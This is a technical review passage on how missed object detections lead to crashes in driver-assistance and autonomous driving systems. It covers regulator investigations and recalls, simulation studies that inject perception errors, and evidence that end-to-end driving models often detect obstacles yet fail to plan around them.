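Recent cases come mostly from regulatory filings, which are much shorter than accident reports. The case most relevant to missed detections involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable assistance system that also requires supervision. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility.

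By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that glare and airborne obscurants degraded the cameras, and that the system did not detect this or warn the driver until immediately before the crash. While reviewing Tesla's responses, the agency found more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

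A longer deletion limit might have kept a vehicle in the plan after FSD lost track of it, but it could not have helped with a vehicle that FSD never detected. The agency does not say how many crashes involved each failure, or how many there were in total.

The investigation is mainly about the degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well. If it does, it can alert the driver in time, even if the car ahead is still missed. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, and according to its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation moved to a more intensive stage in March. A second document with the same title opens that stage, extends it to about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six more recent incidents. In July, *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, relayed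 a report by the news site Electrek that NHTSA had asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document whose name translates as "radar saves us". The agency apparently wants to know whether Tesla recognised the weakness of a camera-only system.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 105 vehicles in July 2026 for a related weakness. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. An incident in Las Vegas on 20 June prompted the recall. Quartz (2026) reports that an empty Zoox vehicle came upon smoke hiding a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The vehicle braked sharply and stopped, and a remote employee backed it out. No one was hurt.

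The Zoox problem resembles the Tesla case, in which the system failed to recognise a condition that hides objects. It is not a missed detection in the strict sense, because smoke isn't an object like a car or a pedestrian. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* reports that Zoox describes the update as improving an ability the software already had. The regulator's concern was wider. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) notes that the regulator's head had warned the week before of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

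An earlier Zoox recall is a close example of a lost track. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) covers situations in which a person is lying on the ground right beside a vehicle that is stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s. In rare cases, the vehicle may drive off without continuing to detect the person. Zoox argues that the risk does not arise at higher speeds, partly because the system is highly unlikely to lose track of a person while the vehicle is moving. The danger arises when the vehicle sets off after the track has ended too early, because the space next to the car then appears clear to the planner.

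Two other recalls look similar but involve different links in the chain, and a better detector would probably not have prevented either defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers 270 Zoox vehicles. The defect description reproduced in CarComplaintData's *Recall 25E029000* (2025) refers to an inaccurate prediction when another vehicle approaches slowly from the side and stops. The Zoox vehicle had evidently detected the other vehicle but misjudged what it would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers 332 vehicles, and the defect is that cars crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. The description mentions no missed object, so this seems to be a planning error.

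### What the public records leave out

Sorting crashes this way depends heavily on a few words, often chosen by the manufacturer. Even the Tempe report lists only the moments when the class or predicted path changed. It contains no confidence scores or frame-by-frame detections, so readers cannot use it to calculate a miss rate or check why the lidar kept changing its classification.

The Tesla records are less complete. The car in Williston had no event data recorder, and no commercial tool could read its control unit, so investigators relied on Tesla's software to extract and interpret the data. They received 53 variables covering 42 hours, but the recovered camera images came from an unrelated earlier event. The data contain no record of the truck, which could mean that the network proposed no box, that the box scored too low, or that a later step rejected it. In the FSD investigation,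 NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

Redactions also remove information about why crashes happened. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. A phantom object could have caused such a stop, as could many other things, but Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with federal crash records more generally.

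Fuller logs of the crashes would still not show how dangerous a lost track is, because investigators select their cases by outcome. They see the lost tracks that ended in a crash and none of the others. By Bayes' rule:

P(crash | lost track) = P(lost track | crash) × P(crash) / P(lost track)

Crash reports alone cannot show how often a lost track leads to a crash. Suppose that one pedestrian encounter in 10 million ends in a crash, and that every such crash involves a lost track. If the system loses track in one encounter in 100, a lost track leads to a crash once in 100,000 times, but if it loses track in only one encounter in 100,000, a lost track leads to a crash once in 100 times. The crash reports would look the same in both cases.

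The published report on the Tempe crash includes no count of how often the system had changed a pedestrian's classification and lost the tracking history without anyone being hurt. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the investigators that they sometimes met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber could have made the count from its recordings of those encounters.

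## What happens in simulation when detections are deliberately removed?

Unlike crash records, a simulator lets researchers compare how often a car crashes with and without a missed detection. They delete an object from the list that the planner receives, let the car drive on, and count the collisions in both cases. The results range from almost no effect to a collision in more than a quarter of runs. Most of this variation depends on which detections they delete, for how long, and at what point in the processing chain.

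### Building a perception error model

Piazzoni and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. They replaced the sensors and all the perception software with a single function, a perception error model, which takes the true objects in the simulated world and returns the objects that the driving system would have reported:

reported objects = true objects + error

The error can be a missed object, a phantom object, a wrong class, or a wrong value such as position or size. *CoPEM* (2022) splits the function into two parts. The first determines whether the system detects an object, and the second randomly samples errors in the object's position and other properties. Each area around the car can have its own pair of parts, for example one pair with a high detection rate for the space in front and another with a lower rate farther away.

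Piazzoni and colleagues set their first models by hand. To imitate a particular detector, researchers have to fit the model to that detector's mistakes. Sadeghi and colleagues did this for a detector that combines camera and lidar data:

1. They ran the detector on nuScenes recordings in which people had already labelled the true objects.
2. They matched the detections to the labels. Each object in each frame became one example, either missed or detected with a certain position error.
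3. They trained a small neural network to predict the chance of a detection, and the likely position error, from an object's position, size, heading and class and from how much of it nearer objects hide. The network learned from 90% of the scenes, and they tested it on the rest.
4. In simulation, the network gives each true object a chance of detection. A random draw then decides whether the object stays on the list.

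A simplified formula shows how such a model can also take the previous frame into account. The coefficients are illustrative:

chance of a miss = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = −4 + 0.04 × distance + 3 × hidden share + 4 × missed last frame

The hidden share runs from 0 to 1, and the last variable is 1 after a miss and 0 after a detection. For a fully visible car 30 metres away that the detector found in the previous frame, the chance of a miss is 6%. If half the car is hidden, the chance rises to 21%. If the car is fully visible but the detector missed it in the previous frame, the chance is 77%.

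Over time, about one in eleven of that car's gaps lasts ten frames or more. Without the last term, gaps that long would almost never occur. Piazzoni and colleagues' two-state model had only this kind of memory, with average times in one state of up to 10 seconds.

The network of Sadeghi and colleagues has no such term. It can still produce long runs of misses for a car that is mostly hidden, because the car stays hidden from one frame to the next. But if the real detector misses a car because it is dark, the network does not make another miss more likely in the next frame. Before their search, they adjusted the driving system until 100 random samples of errors in each scenario caused no collision. Those samples therefore probably contained few long runs of misses for clearly visible cars. Even if the samples were realistic, no collisions in 100 samples is compatible with a collision rate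 of up to about 3%.

### Errors instead of images

Instead of removing detections directly, researchers can generate artificial camera images or lidar points and run the real detector on them. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, argue against this because simulating images at a real camera's resolution and rate takes a lot of computing, and because simulated sensors did not yet resemble real ones closely enough.

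Simulation still takes much longer when it has to generate camera images. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, simulating a few seconds of driving took 17 seconds on one graphics processor when a generative model produced the front-camera video, and 0.9 seconds when the planner reused recorded images. An error model needs no images. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) report in *EMPERROR* that their error model produces detections for about 190 scenes per second on a single graphics card.

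Simulators are harder to compare on realism. *RECAST* (2026) tested one planner in the same reconstructed streets and changed only how the simulator drew the other cars. The planner avoided a collision in 22.2% of runs with one method and in 63.0% with the other, so the rendering can cause crashes in simulation. The generative model in *Beyond the Benchmark* did better on a narrower check, in which the planner made the same stop-or-go decision on generated and original images in 99.0% of frames.

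An error model avoids this problem because the planner never receives an image. But its errors must follow the same distribution as real ones, including how long they last. It can reproduce only the kinds of miss that occur in the recordings it was built from, whereas a rendered scene might reveal a new one.

### Six kinds of error at one intersection

Nascimento and colleagues compared missed detections with five other errors in a study they posted in October 2025 and revised in November 2026. The ego vehicle must cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five cars with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. Its controller predicts the gaps between the cars, chooses the nearest gap it can reach, and times its arrival for the middle of it.

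They ran the crossing 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them. They report odds ratios, which are the odds of a collision with the error divided by the odds without it. The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. They give the odds without injected errors as 0.01, but the standard error implies a value of about 0.013, or a collision in about 1.3% of runs. The last column of the table is calculated from that value.

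| Injected error | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Approximate collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| Missed detection of one car | 5.20 (3.91 to 6.88) | 6.3% |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.92 (3.69 to 6.54) | 6.0% |
| All positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 (1.94 to 3.27) | 3.2% |
| Phantom car | 2.23 (1.53 to 3.17) | 2.8% |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 (1.11 to 2.81) | 2.3% |
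| All distances wrong by a common factor | 1.46 (0.68 to 2.74) | 1.9% (not significant) |

The controller's design probably explains why misses had the worst results. When a car disappears from the list, the gaps in front of and behind it merge into one, and the middle of the merged gap is roughly where the missing car is.

The effect also depended on which car the error involved. Errors involving the first car in the line multiplied the odds by 6.1 and those involving the second by 5.0, but errors involving the third cut the odds to about a quarter of the normal level. These figures combine missed cars and phantoms. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the pattern to the starting speeds and positions in this scenario.

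The study also compared permanent errors with intermittent ones, but its odds ratios understate the difference because, on average, only about 18% of the runs in the permanent group contained any error. For permanent errors, the simulator made one random draw at the start of each run, with an error probability between 1% and 50%. For intermittent errors, it made a new draw every 14.5 milliseconds, so nearly every run contained many brief errors.

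Across all six types of error, the odds ratios for a collision are 3.86 for permanent errors and 2.34 for intermittent ones, which correspond to collision rates of about 4.8% and 3.0%. If the unaffected runs in the permanent group crashed at the normal rate of 1.3%, about 20% of the affected ones must have crashed. On that assumption, runs affected by a permanent error were about seven times as likely to crash as runs with an intermittent one.

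Another measure in the study, the closest distance between the ego vehicle and another car, is less reliable. It averaged 8.62 metres without injected errors and 1.73 metres less in the permanent group. If only 18% of the runs in that group contained an error, the errors would have had to shorten the distance in those runs by about 9.5 metres, more than the 8.62-metre average, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision counts seem less affected, because the odds of a collision did not rise significantly when the error probability was only 1% or 5%.

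### Searching for errors that cause a crash

Random errors rarely hit the worst moment, so Sadeghi and colleagues searched for it. They first removed one vehicle at a time from the detections for a whole simulated drive, to find which vehicles caused a crash when missed. For each of these vehicles, they shortened the period of missed detections step by step to find the shortest one that still caused a crash.

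The second stage made random changes to this sequence. It turned some misses back into detections, added small position and heading errors, and kept a change only if the car still crashed and the detections now scored better. The result depends on the score. The standard nuScenes score treats ten scattered misses and ten misses in a row alike, so they built a second score that penalises long gaps:

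gap-penalised score = (nuScenes score + 1 − longest gap as a share of the track) / 2

Suppose the detector misses a vehicle in 40 of 400 frames. If the misses are consecutive, the longest gap is 10% of the track and lowers the score by 0.05. If no two misses are adjacent, the longest gap is one frame and lowers the score by about 0.001. Sadeghi and colleagues chose this penalty because a tracker can usually bridge flickering detections, but a continuous gap can cause it to delete the track.

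A third search looked for the sequence that the error model rated most plausible. The table gives the number of missed frames in the crash-causing sequence each search found. The first two scenarios use a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model, and the other three use a planner that optimises a whole trajectory.

| Scenario | Shortest single gap | Best nuScenes score | Best gap-penalised score | Most plausible |
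|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car at constant speed | 172 | 148 | 63 | 145 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 67 | 35 | 60 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 63 | 22 | 2 | 40 |
| Turning right | 70 | 27 | 6 | 41 |
| Turning left | 48 | 1 | 1 | 47 |

When the search was penalised for long gaps in detection, it replaced most of the misses with position errors averaging between 5 and 55 centimetres. When it was optimised for plausibility instead, it kept most of the misses and added almost no position error. Both kinds of sequence end in a crash, but the second is closer to an ordinary failure in which the detector loses a car for a while. Sadeghi and colleagues suspect that their error model does not penalise some misses enough.

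Following a car at constant speed was the hardest case to make fail, and at first it took misses in more than a third of the frames. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that the planner only has to adjust its speed in this case. The turns and the overtaking manoeuvre cross another vehicle's path, and a few errors at the right moment were enough to cause a failure.

The crash sequences ranked among the most plausible 5% by the error model's own measure, compared with the real detector's errors on nuScenes. They are not necessarily common, because an enormous number of other sequences are about as plausible but harmless. A search can also use a causal network of the driving system to choose changes instead of making them at random.

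### A learned planner and a generative error model

Models that treat each object separately leave out errors that objects share. A camera detector may report one car twice at different distances, or give a whole row of parked cars the same wrong heading. Hanselmann and colleagues built a model that processes all the objects in a scene together with the map, so it can reproduce these patterns and also add objects that aren't there. They fitted it to three camera detectors, and in each case its precision curve deviated from the real detector's by 15% to 32% less than the best simpler model's did.

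They then tested a planner that had learned to imitate human driving on nuScenes. Each test took one moment from a recording, gave the planner the detections, and checked whether its planned path for the next three seconds would hit anything. The path would have hit something in 3.2 to 3.4% of cases with the real detectors' output, and in 3.4 to 3.6% with typical errors from the error model. These similar rates suggest that the error model imitates the real detectors well.

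Next, they searched the model's range of error patterns for ones that would make the plan collide. When the search had to stay close to typical errors, the collision rate rose to between 4.3 and 4.8%. With more freedom, it rose to between 5.9 and 6.3%, which was 65 to 85% above the starting rate, depending on the detector. The errors found were no larger than the real detector's usual ones. They mostly changed the planned speed, for example by making the planner accelerate in stationary traffic or brake suddenly.

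This was an open-loop test, so the planner could not correct its path after a later detection. The search also used every kind of error at once, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from misses.

### Better detection and better driving

*Beyond the Benchmark* (November 2026) ran the two planners in closed-loop drives, giving them the output of real detectors as well as the true objects. The test used a 13.2-kilometre recording of downtown driving and three detectors, each in its released form and in a version corrected for the new car's cameras. Each 16-second drive, called an event, failed if the car had an at-fault collision, left the road, broke a traffic rule or stalled.

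Of the two planners, PDM-Closed follows rules, while Diffusion Planner learned from human driving. *Dash2Sim* (2026) found that they fail differently in simulated roadworks even without perception errors. PDM-Closed had far fewer collisions but often barely moved, while in one scene Diffusion Planner steered into a coned-off area towards a parked truck.

The table sorts the detectors by mean average precision for vehicles.

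| Objects given to the planner | Mean average precision | PDM-Closed: success | PDM-Closed: collisions | Diffusion Planner: success | Diffusion Planner: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A, released | 0.029 | 71.4% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 38.3% |
| Detector B, released | 0.204 | 76.3% | 19.9% | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Detector C, released | 0.346 | 79.9% | 17.0% | 56.1% | 31.0% |
| Detector B, corrected | 0.405 | 82.4% | 12.7% | 58.9% | 27.2% |
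| Detector C, corrected | 0.446 | 80.5% | 15.2% | 58.0% | 27.3% |
| Detector A, corrected | 0.450 | 79.9% | 15.2% | 60.7% | 25.8% |
| True objects in camera view | – | 89.7% | 6.9% | 56.8% | 29.5% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where PDM-Closed succeeded in 71.4% of events even though the detector had a precision score of 0.029 and found almost nothing reliably. In most of those events, the car apparently either did not need to react to another vehicle or reacted to the few that the detector reported. The collision rate is a better guide to safety, and it was nearly four times as high as when the planner received the true objects.

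Better detection helped PDM-Closed most with the weaker detectors. Correcting detector A raised the planner's success by 8.5 percentage points and correcting detector B by 6.1, but correcting detector C, which started higher, raised it by only 0.6. Among the best three detectors, a higher precision score did not mean better driving. Even in the best result, 12.7% of events ended in a collision, compared with 6.9% with true objects, so perception errors still accounted for a large part of the collisions.

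Detection quality mattered much less for Diffusion Planner, as long as the detector did not miss almost everything. The planner succeeded more often with four of the six detector versions than with the true objects. *Beyond the Benchmark* gives no margins of error for this comparison, so the differences may be chance. A shorter object list may also suit this planner in some scenes. The paper concludes that the planner itself limits the result.

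Other road users followed their recorded paths, which can produce collisions that would not happen in real traffic. *AETHER* (2026) measured this effect by running the same planners against recorded and reactive cars. With recorded cars, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into the back of the ego vehicle. With reactive cars, nearly all of these rear-end collisions disappeared, but the number of at-fault collisions did not change significantly. *Beyond the Benchmark* counts only at-fault collisions, so this problem probably has little effect on its results.

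A second test from the same month found even fewer harmful misses. Pham and colleagues ran several versions of a detector on 155 simulated routes, three times each, with a controller that could only brake. They counted a collision as preventable if it was frontal and the need to brake arose early enough. Their method, which concentrates detection where a miss would change the braking action, had 2 preventable collisions in 465 runs, and the alternatives had between 5 and 8. A detector that processed images at full resolution had 6. These counts are too small to rank the detectors, but they suggest that on ordinary simulated routes, a reasonable detector rarely causes a crash that braking could have prevented.

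### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies introduce errors at different points in the driving system. Nascimento and colleagues removed cars from the information that reaches the controller, after any tracking would have taken place. Piazzoni and colleagues also bypassed Apollo's whole perception system, including its tracker. In both studies, a simulated "missed detection" is in effect a lost track. Sadeghi and colleagues removed objects before the tracker, which could keep estimating an object's position for up to a second without new detections, so they needed long gaps or additional position errors to cause a crash. The odds ratio of 5.20 therefore measures the danger when the controller has no record of a car. A single missed frame in a system with a good tracker would be much less dangerous.

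The length of the detection gap has a similar effect. When Ganiuly and colleagues removed the lead car from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, collisions occurred in 27.3% of highway runs. At the intersection, permanent errors were by far the worst. Piazzoni and colleagues likewise found that the longest gap mattered more than the share of frames with a detection.

The choice of scenario affects collision rates in the same direction. When five cars have right of way, nearly every detection matters, and the searches deliberately pick the worst moment for a miss. The recorded drive in *Beyond the Benchmark* and the routes of Pham and colleagues contain many stretches where no other car matters. A high collision rate in the first group and a low one in the second can both be correct, because the first shows what happens if a miss comes at a bad time, while the second also reflects how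 often that happens.

Which errors matter also depends on the planner. PDM-Closed lost 18 percentage points of success when its detector found almost nothing, while Diffusion Planner lost 9, partly because its success rate was lower to begin with. Cong and Luong tested PDM-Closed on recorded traffic and gave it only the objects that a real detector reported, including false ones. Changing the image resolution altered the planner's safety score in 45 situations, but in only 6 when they removed the false objects and kept the misses. For that planner and those scenes, false objects explained most of the difference between the two resolutions. At the intersection that Nascimento and colleagues studied, misses were clearly worse than false objects.

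### How closely simulated misses resemble real ones

In some studies, the removed detections are not meant to be realistic. Nascimento and colleagues drew intermittent errors independently every 14.5 milliseconds, which produces a rapid flicker unlike misses from any known cause. Their permanent errors are more like what happens when the detector never finds a car. They warn that their numbers apply only to their scenario and controller.

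Fitted models do better on average. Sadeghi and colleagues found that their model and the real detector had similar distributions of both the standard score and the gap-penalised score. The gap-penalised score includes the longest gap, so the model must reproduce some of the clustering. But people labelled the nuScenes objects only twice a second, so a model fitted to those labels cannot learn whether a miss in one frame is followed by another a tenth of a second later. That is the time scale on which many trackers decide whether to delete a track.

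A model fitted to one set of recordings can also fail on another. Cong and Luong fitted a model to 46,469 objects from KITTI and used it to predict how much recall their detector would gain at the higher resolution on a different set of recordings. The predicted gain was 0.34, and the measured gain was 0.12. A planner test based on the model would have exaggerated the benefit of better images, since it found far more situations in which the resolution mattered.

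*Beyond the Benchmark* uses a real detector's output, which avoids fitting a model of the misses and preserves the way they naturally occur in runs. However, the detections apparently come from the original recording, so the viewpoint is fixed. If the simulated car brakes late and ends up 5 metres closer to a stopped vehicle than the recording car was, a real camera would show that vehicle larger and the detector might find it, but the simulated planner still receives the miss.

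## Do end-to-end driving models pass on missed detections in the same way?

The experiments above deleted an object from a list and gave the shortened list to a planner. An end-to-end driving model is a single neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path, and its planning part does not need such a list. It works from internal features, so the model can fail to report a car and still steer around it. The model can also report a car and still drive into it. In recent closed-loop tests, crashes into detected vehicles were far more common than crashes into undetected ones.

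### What UniAD's parts share

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, presented UniAD, which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls a conceptual turning point. UniAD processes each set of camera images in five steps:

1. An encoder converts the images into a top-down grid of 200 by 200 cells. Each cell covers about half a metre and holds 256 numbers, whose meaning comes entirely from training.
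2. The tracker keeps a vector of 256 numbers, called a token or query, for each candidate object. It fills the token with information from the grid and derives a box, a class and a score from it. It accepts a new object at a score of 0.4 and deletes a track once the score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds.
3. Two forecasting modules use the tokens of the tracked objects to predict where each object will go and which cells it will occupy.
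4. The planner has a token for the ego vehicle. It collects information directly from the grid by attention, which is a weighted average over the cells with learned weights, and outputs six positions for the next three seconds.
5. A final step shifts this path away from the cells that the forecast marks as occupied.

The box list is therefore only one of several outputs. Training adds up the errors of all the tasks and adjusts the network to reduce the sum:

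total loss = tracking + mapping + motion forecasting + occupancy + planning

A planning error can thus change how the tracker fills its tokens. But Hu and colleagues train tracking and mapping first, then freeze the encoder before adding the planning error, so planning can change how the later parts use the grid but not how the encoder fills it.

Other models have no detection task. *NTR* (2026) calls these perception-free, in contrast to perception-based models such as UniAD. They don't output a list of object boxes, so researchers can't count their missed detections without adding a separate detector.

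### When the box is missing but the information is not

Suppose UniAD gives a newly visible stopped car a score of 0.3. The tracker doesn't report the car, the forecast marks its cells as free, and the final step doesn't move the path to avoid it. However, the feature grid still holds the information that produced the score, and the planner reads that grid, so it could still respond to the car.

Hu and colleagues show one scene where the planner seems to have drawn on information about cars that the tracker missed. The tracker missed a fast car approaching an intersection, then found it one frame later, and it missed a stationary car in both frames. The planner's attention was strong at both cars while they were missing from the tracker's output. However, they chose this single open-loop example themselves, and attention weights show where the planner drew information from but not whether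 that information changed the path.

UniAD's ablation tests, which add one component at a time, give a rough idea of how much each route matters. Letting the planner read the grid cut the share of plans that hit something within one second from 0.56% to 0.35%, but the three-second share fell only from 1.64% to 1.58%. Adding the occupancy step, which relies on tracked objects, cut the three-second share from 1.39% to 1.05%. These tests are also open loop, but they suggest that the tracker still matters a great deal for UniAD, even though the planner can bypass it.

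### Predicting collisions from the tokens

If the tokens contain traces of objects that the model failed to report, another network might be able to use those traces. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xiong, Liu and colleagues tested this on the models UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive. They left the models unchanged and trained a small monitor on 700 nuScenes scenes to predict whether the planned path would lead to a collision within three seconds, then tested it on 150 other scenes.

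The test is open loop. A plan counts as colliding if a road user in the recording comes within about a metre of the planned path, so near misses count too. By this definition, 7.4 to 8.1% of the plans collided.

For each collision, Xiong and colleagues identified the first object that the path would hit. They counted it as detected if the model had reported a vehicle within 2 metres of it with a score of at least 0.2. The model had missed the object in 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions. It had detected the object in another 71 to 85%, but this figure doesn't separate wrong forecasts from bad plans. The rest involved objects such as debris, which the nuScenes detection test doesn't cover.

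The table shows the percentage of collisions the monitor caught when allowed to raise false alarms on 10% of the harmless plans. Random guessing would catch 10%. One version of the monitor uses only the tokens, and the other also uses the predicted paths of other road users relative to the plan.

| Model | Collisions with a missed object | Tokens only: missed / detected objects | Tokens and paths: missed / detected objects |
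|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 10.6% | 12.5% / 56.9% | 17.5% / 78.8% |
| VAD | 20.7% | 42.7% / 56.7% | 75.0% / 69.8% |
| GenAD | 12.7% | 48.3% / 65.8% | 63.8% / 77.0% |
| SparseDrive | 13.0% | 51.7% / 64.5% | 77.6% / 72.9% |

UniAD's tokens gave almost no warning of collisions with missed objects. The monitor caught about 5 of 40 such collisions, hardly more than expected by chance. For the other three models, it caught roughly half.

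The likely reason is that UniAD forwards tokens only for objects it tracks. For the other three models, the monitor read the 100 highest-scoring candidates, including many that scored too low to count as detections. In those models, a car with a score of 0.15 is missing from the list of detections, but its token is still available.

UniAD's reported share of missed objects may also be too low. The monitor can't score a frame in which UniAD tracks no vehicle, so Xiong and colleagues excluded 1,369 of 6,019 frames. The excluded frames could include some where UniAD missed the only car nearby.

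The results for the other models do not prove that the tokens hold information about the missed object itself. On these four models, a simpler monitor that read only the plan's token ranked a random collision above a random harmless plan 77 to 81% of the time. That monitor may have learned that some situations, such as dense traffic, are riskier than others. The warning is also not precise enough for a real car. When allowed one false alarm every two minutes, the better monitor caught only 34 to 54% of the dangerous episodes.

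Xiong and colleagues also ran UniAD in closed loop in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that rebuilds nuScenes scenes as camera images and adds a vehicle on a collision course. Braking to a standstill whenever the better monitor raised an alarm cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. Every scenario was dangerous, so the test could not measure the harm from needless braking. In one run with the tokens-only monitor, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, the monitor raised no alarm and the car crashed. In that run, UniAD passed on the missed detection much as a modular system would.

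### When the model detects the threat and crashes anyway

The same simulator includes a baseline that takes UniAD's detections and brakes when one of them lies in a corridor ahead of the car. According to figures that Xiong and colleagues reproduce, this baseline hit stationary vehicles in 9.6% of runs, while UniAD's own planner hit them in 87.8%, or 34.8% with its final collision-avoidance step. So in most runs, UniAD's detections were good enough to avoid the crash, but its planner did not use them well. The baseline was no better overall, because it collided in every frontal and side scenario.

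In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) checked whether two newer models had detected the threat in each of their NeuroNCAP collisions. DiffusionDrive had detected it in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%. They conclude that planning is the bottleneck.

Those shares depend on how often the detector missed the threat, which it rarely did. The crash rates below are calculated from the shares reported for DiffusionDrive.

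| Scenario | Runs with a missed threat | Crash rate when detected | Crash rate when missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 10.2% | 8% | 0% |
| Frontal | 5.7% | 56% | 79% |
| Side | 0% | 50% | – |
| All | 6.9% | 30% | 17% |

In frontal encounters, a missed detection made a crash considerably more likely. With stationary vehicles, DiffusionDrive failed to detect the obstacle in about a tenth of the runs but never hit it. The data don't show whether the planner responded to information that never became a bounding box or the car had enough room to avoid the obstacle anyway.

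The definition of "detected" also favours the planning explanation. A threat counts as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. A vehicle that the model found only after missing it for many frames could still count, and so could one with a badly wrong speed estimate. With a stricter cut-off of 70%, the share of DiffusionDrive's collisions that involve a detected threat falls, but is still 89.3%.

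Seyam and colleagues found stronger evidence by freezing perception and retraining only the planning part of each model on 50 generated scenes, each with a vehicle on a collision course and a safe way out. The collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive, while ordinary driving hardly changed. Roughly half of the collisions were therefore avoidable without any improvement in perception.

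### Seeing a stopped car and not braking for it

Vision-language-action models add a language model to the driving network, and some write out their reasoning before they produce a path. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one of these, Alpamayo-1.5, lacks information about an obstacle, cannot brake, or has the information and fails to act on it.

The study used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. A simple classifier that read the model's internal visual features could tell the two apart almost perfectly. Even so, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle, and at distances of 8 to 12 metres every scene had at least some colliding paths. This part of the study is open loop.

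In closed loop, Cercola and colleagues took recorded scenes and made the vehicle ahead stop in its lane. In 24 scenes, the car had to brake to avoid it. Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the same scene without the stop, and hit the vehicle in 13 of the 24. They then gave the model's path generator the obstacle's exact position as a constraint, without retraining. Collisions fell to zero, so the model was able to brake.

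This is good evidence that the obstacle's position had too little influence on the path, but weaker evidence that the model had perceived the danger in those 13 crashes. The classifier from the first simulator failed on images from the second. After refitting, it was better at telling vehicles from an empty road than at telling stopped vehicles from moving ones. The model may have detected a car ahead without detecting that it had stopped, which would be partly a perception error.

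After a crash, a model's written reasoning, such as "stopping for the car ahead", would also be poor evidence of what the planner had responded to. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the model's reasoning with contradictory instructions in one scene, and the path did not change.

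Another model, Senna, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not an obstacle was present, although it often described the stopped vehicle. Cercola and colleagues do not claim that the models fail for the same reason.

### Does joint training soften the chain or hide it?

Hu and colleagues argue that tokens "soften the compounding error from upstream predictions". This is plausible because tokens and grid cells can keep weak evidence that a threshold would discard. Unlike many modular planners, the planner also trains on the model's own imperfect perception, so it can learn to allow for typical errors.

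There is little evidence that this prevents crashes. The attention example, the ablation tests and the monitor's catch rates for missed objects are all open-loop results. The only hint from closed-loop driving is the group of runs in which DiffusionDrive missed a stationary vehicle but did not hit it.

The opposing argument is that joint training makes it harder to trace how a missed detection leads to an unsafe decision. In the Tempe crash, investigators could follow the error through the software because each step left a record. An end-to-end model can record its detection boxes too, but they don't fully determine the plan. To find out why a car using such a model failed to brake, investigators would have to change one part of the model's input and check whether the plan changes.

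In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed one road user's token at a time from SparseDrive and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing a token is the closest equivalent to deleting a detection. On average, road users that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as those that could not. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as far as a real hazard did. Missing a harmless roadside object could therefore change the car's path, which would not happen with a simple braking rule based only on objects in the car's own lane. Because the researchers judged relevance from the model's detections, they could not examine objects that the model missed.

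Access to the whole grid lets a planner notice a missed car, but it also exposes the planner to details it should ignore. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that planners with this access attended strongly to distant areas that were often hidden or irrelevant. Hiding part of the grid and compressing the rest improved closed-loop driving.

Standard open-loop scores would not reveal either effect. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant objects, the usual error measures changed by less than 0.1 metres. They cite *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024), which showed that these scores barely change even when the model receives no perception input, because the car's current motion predicts most of its motion over the next few seconds.

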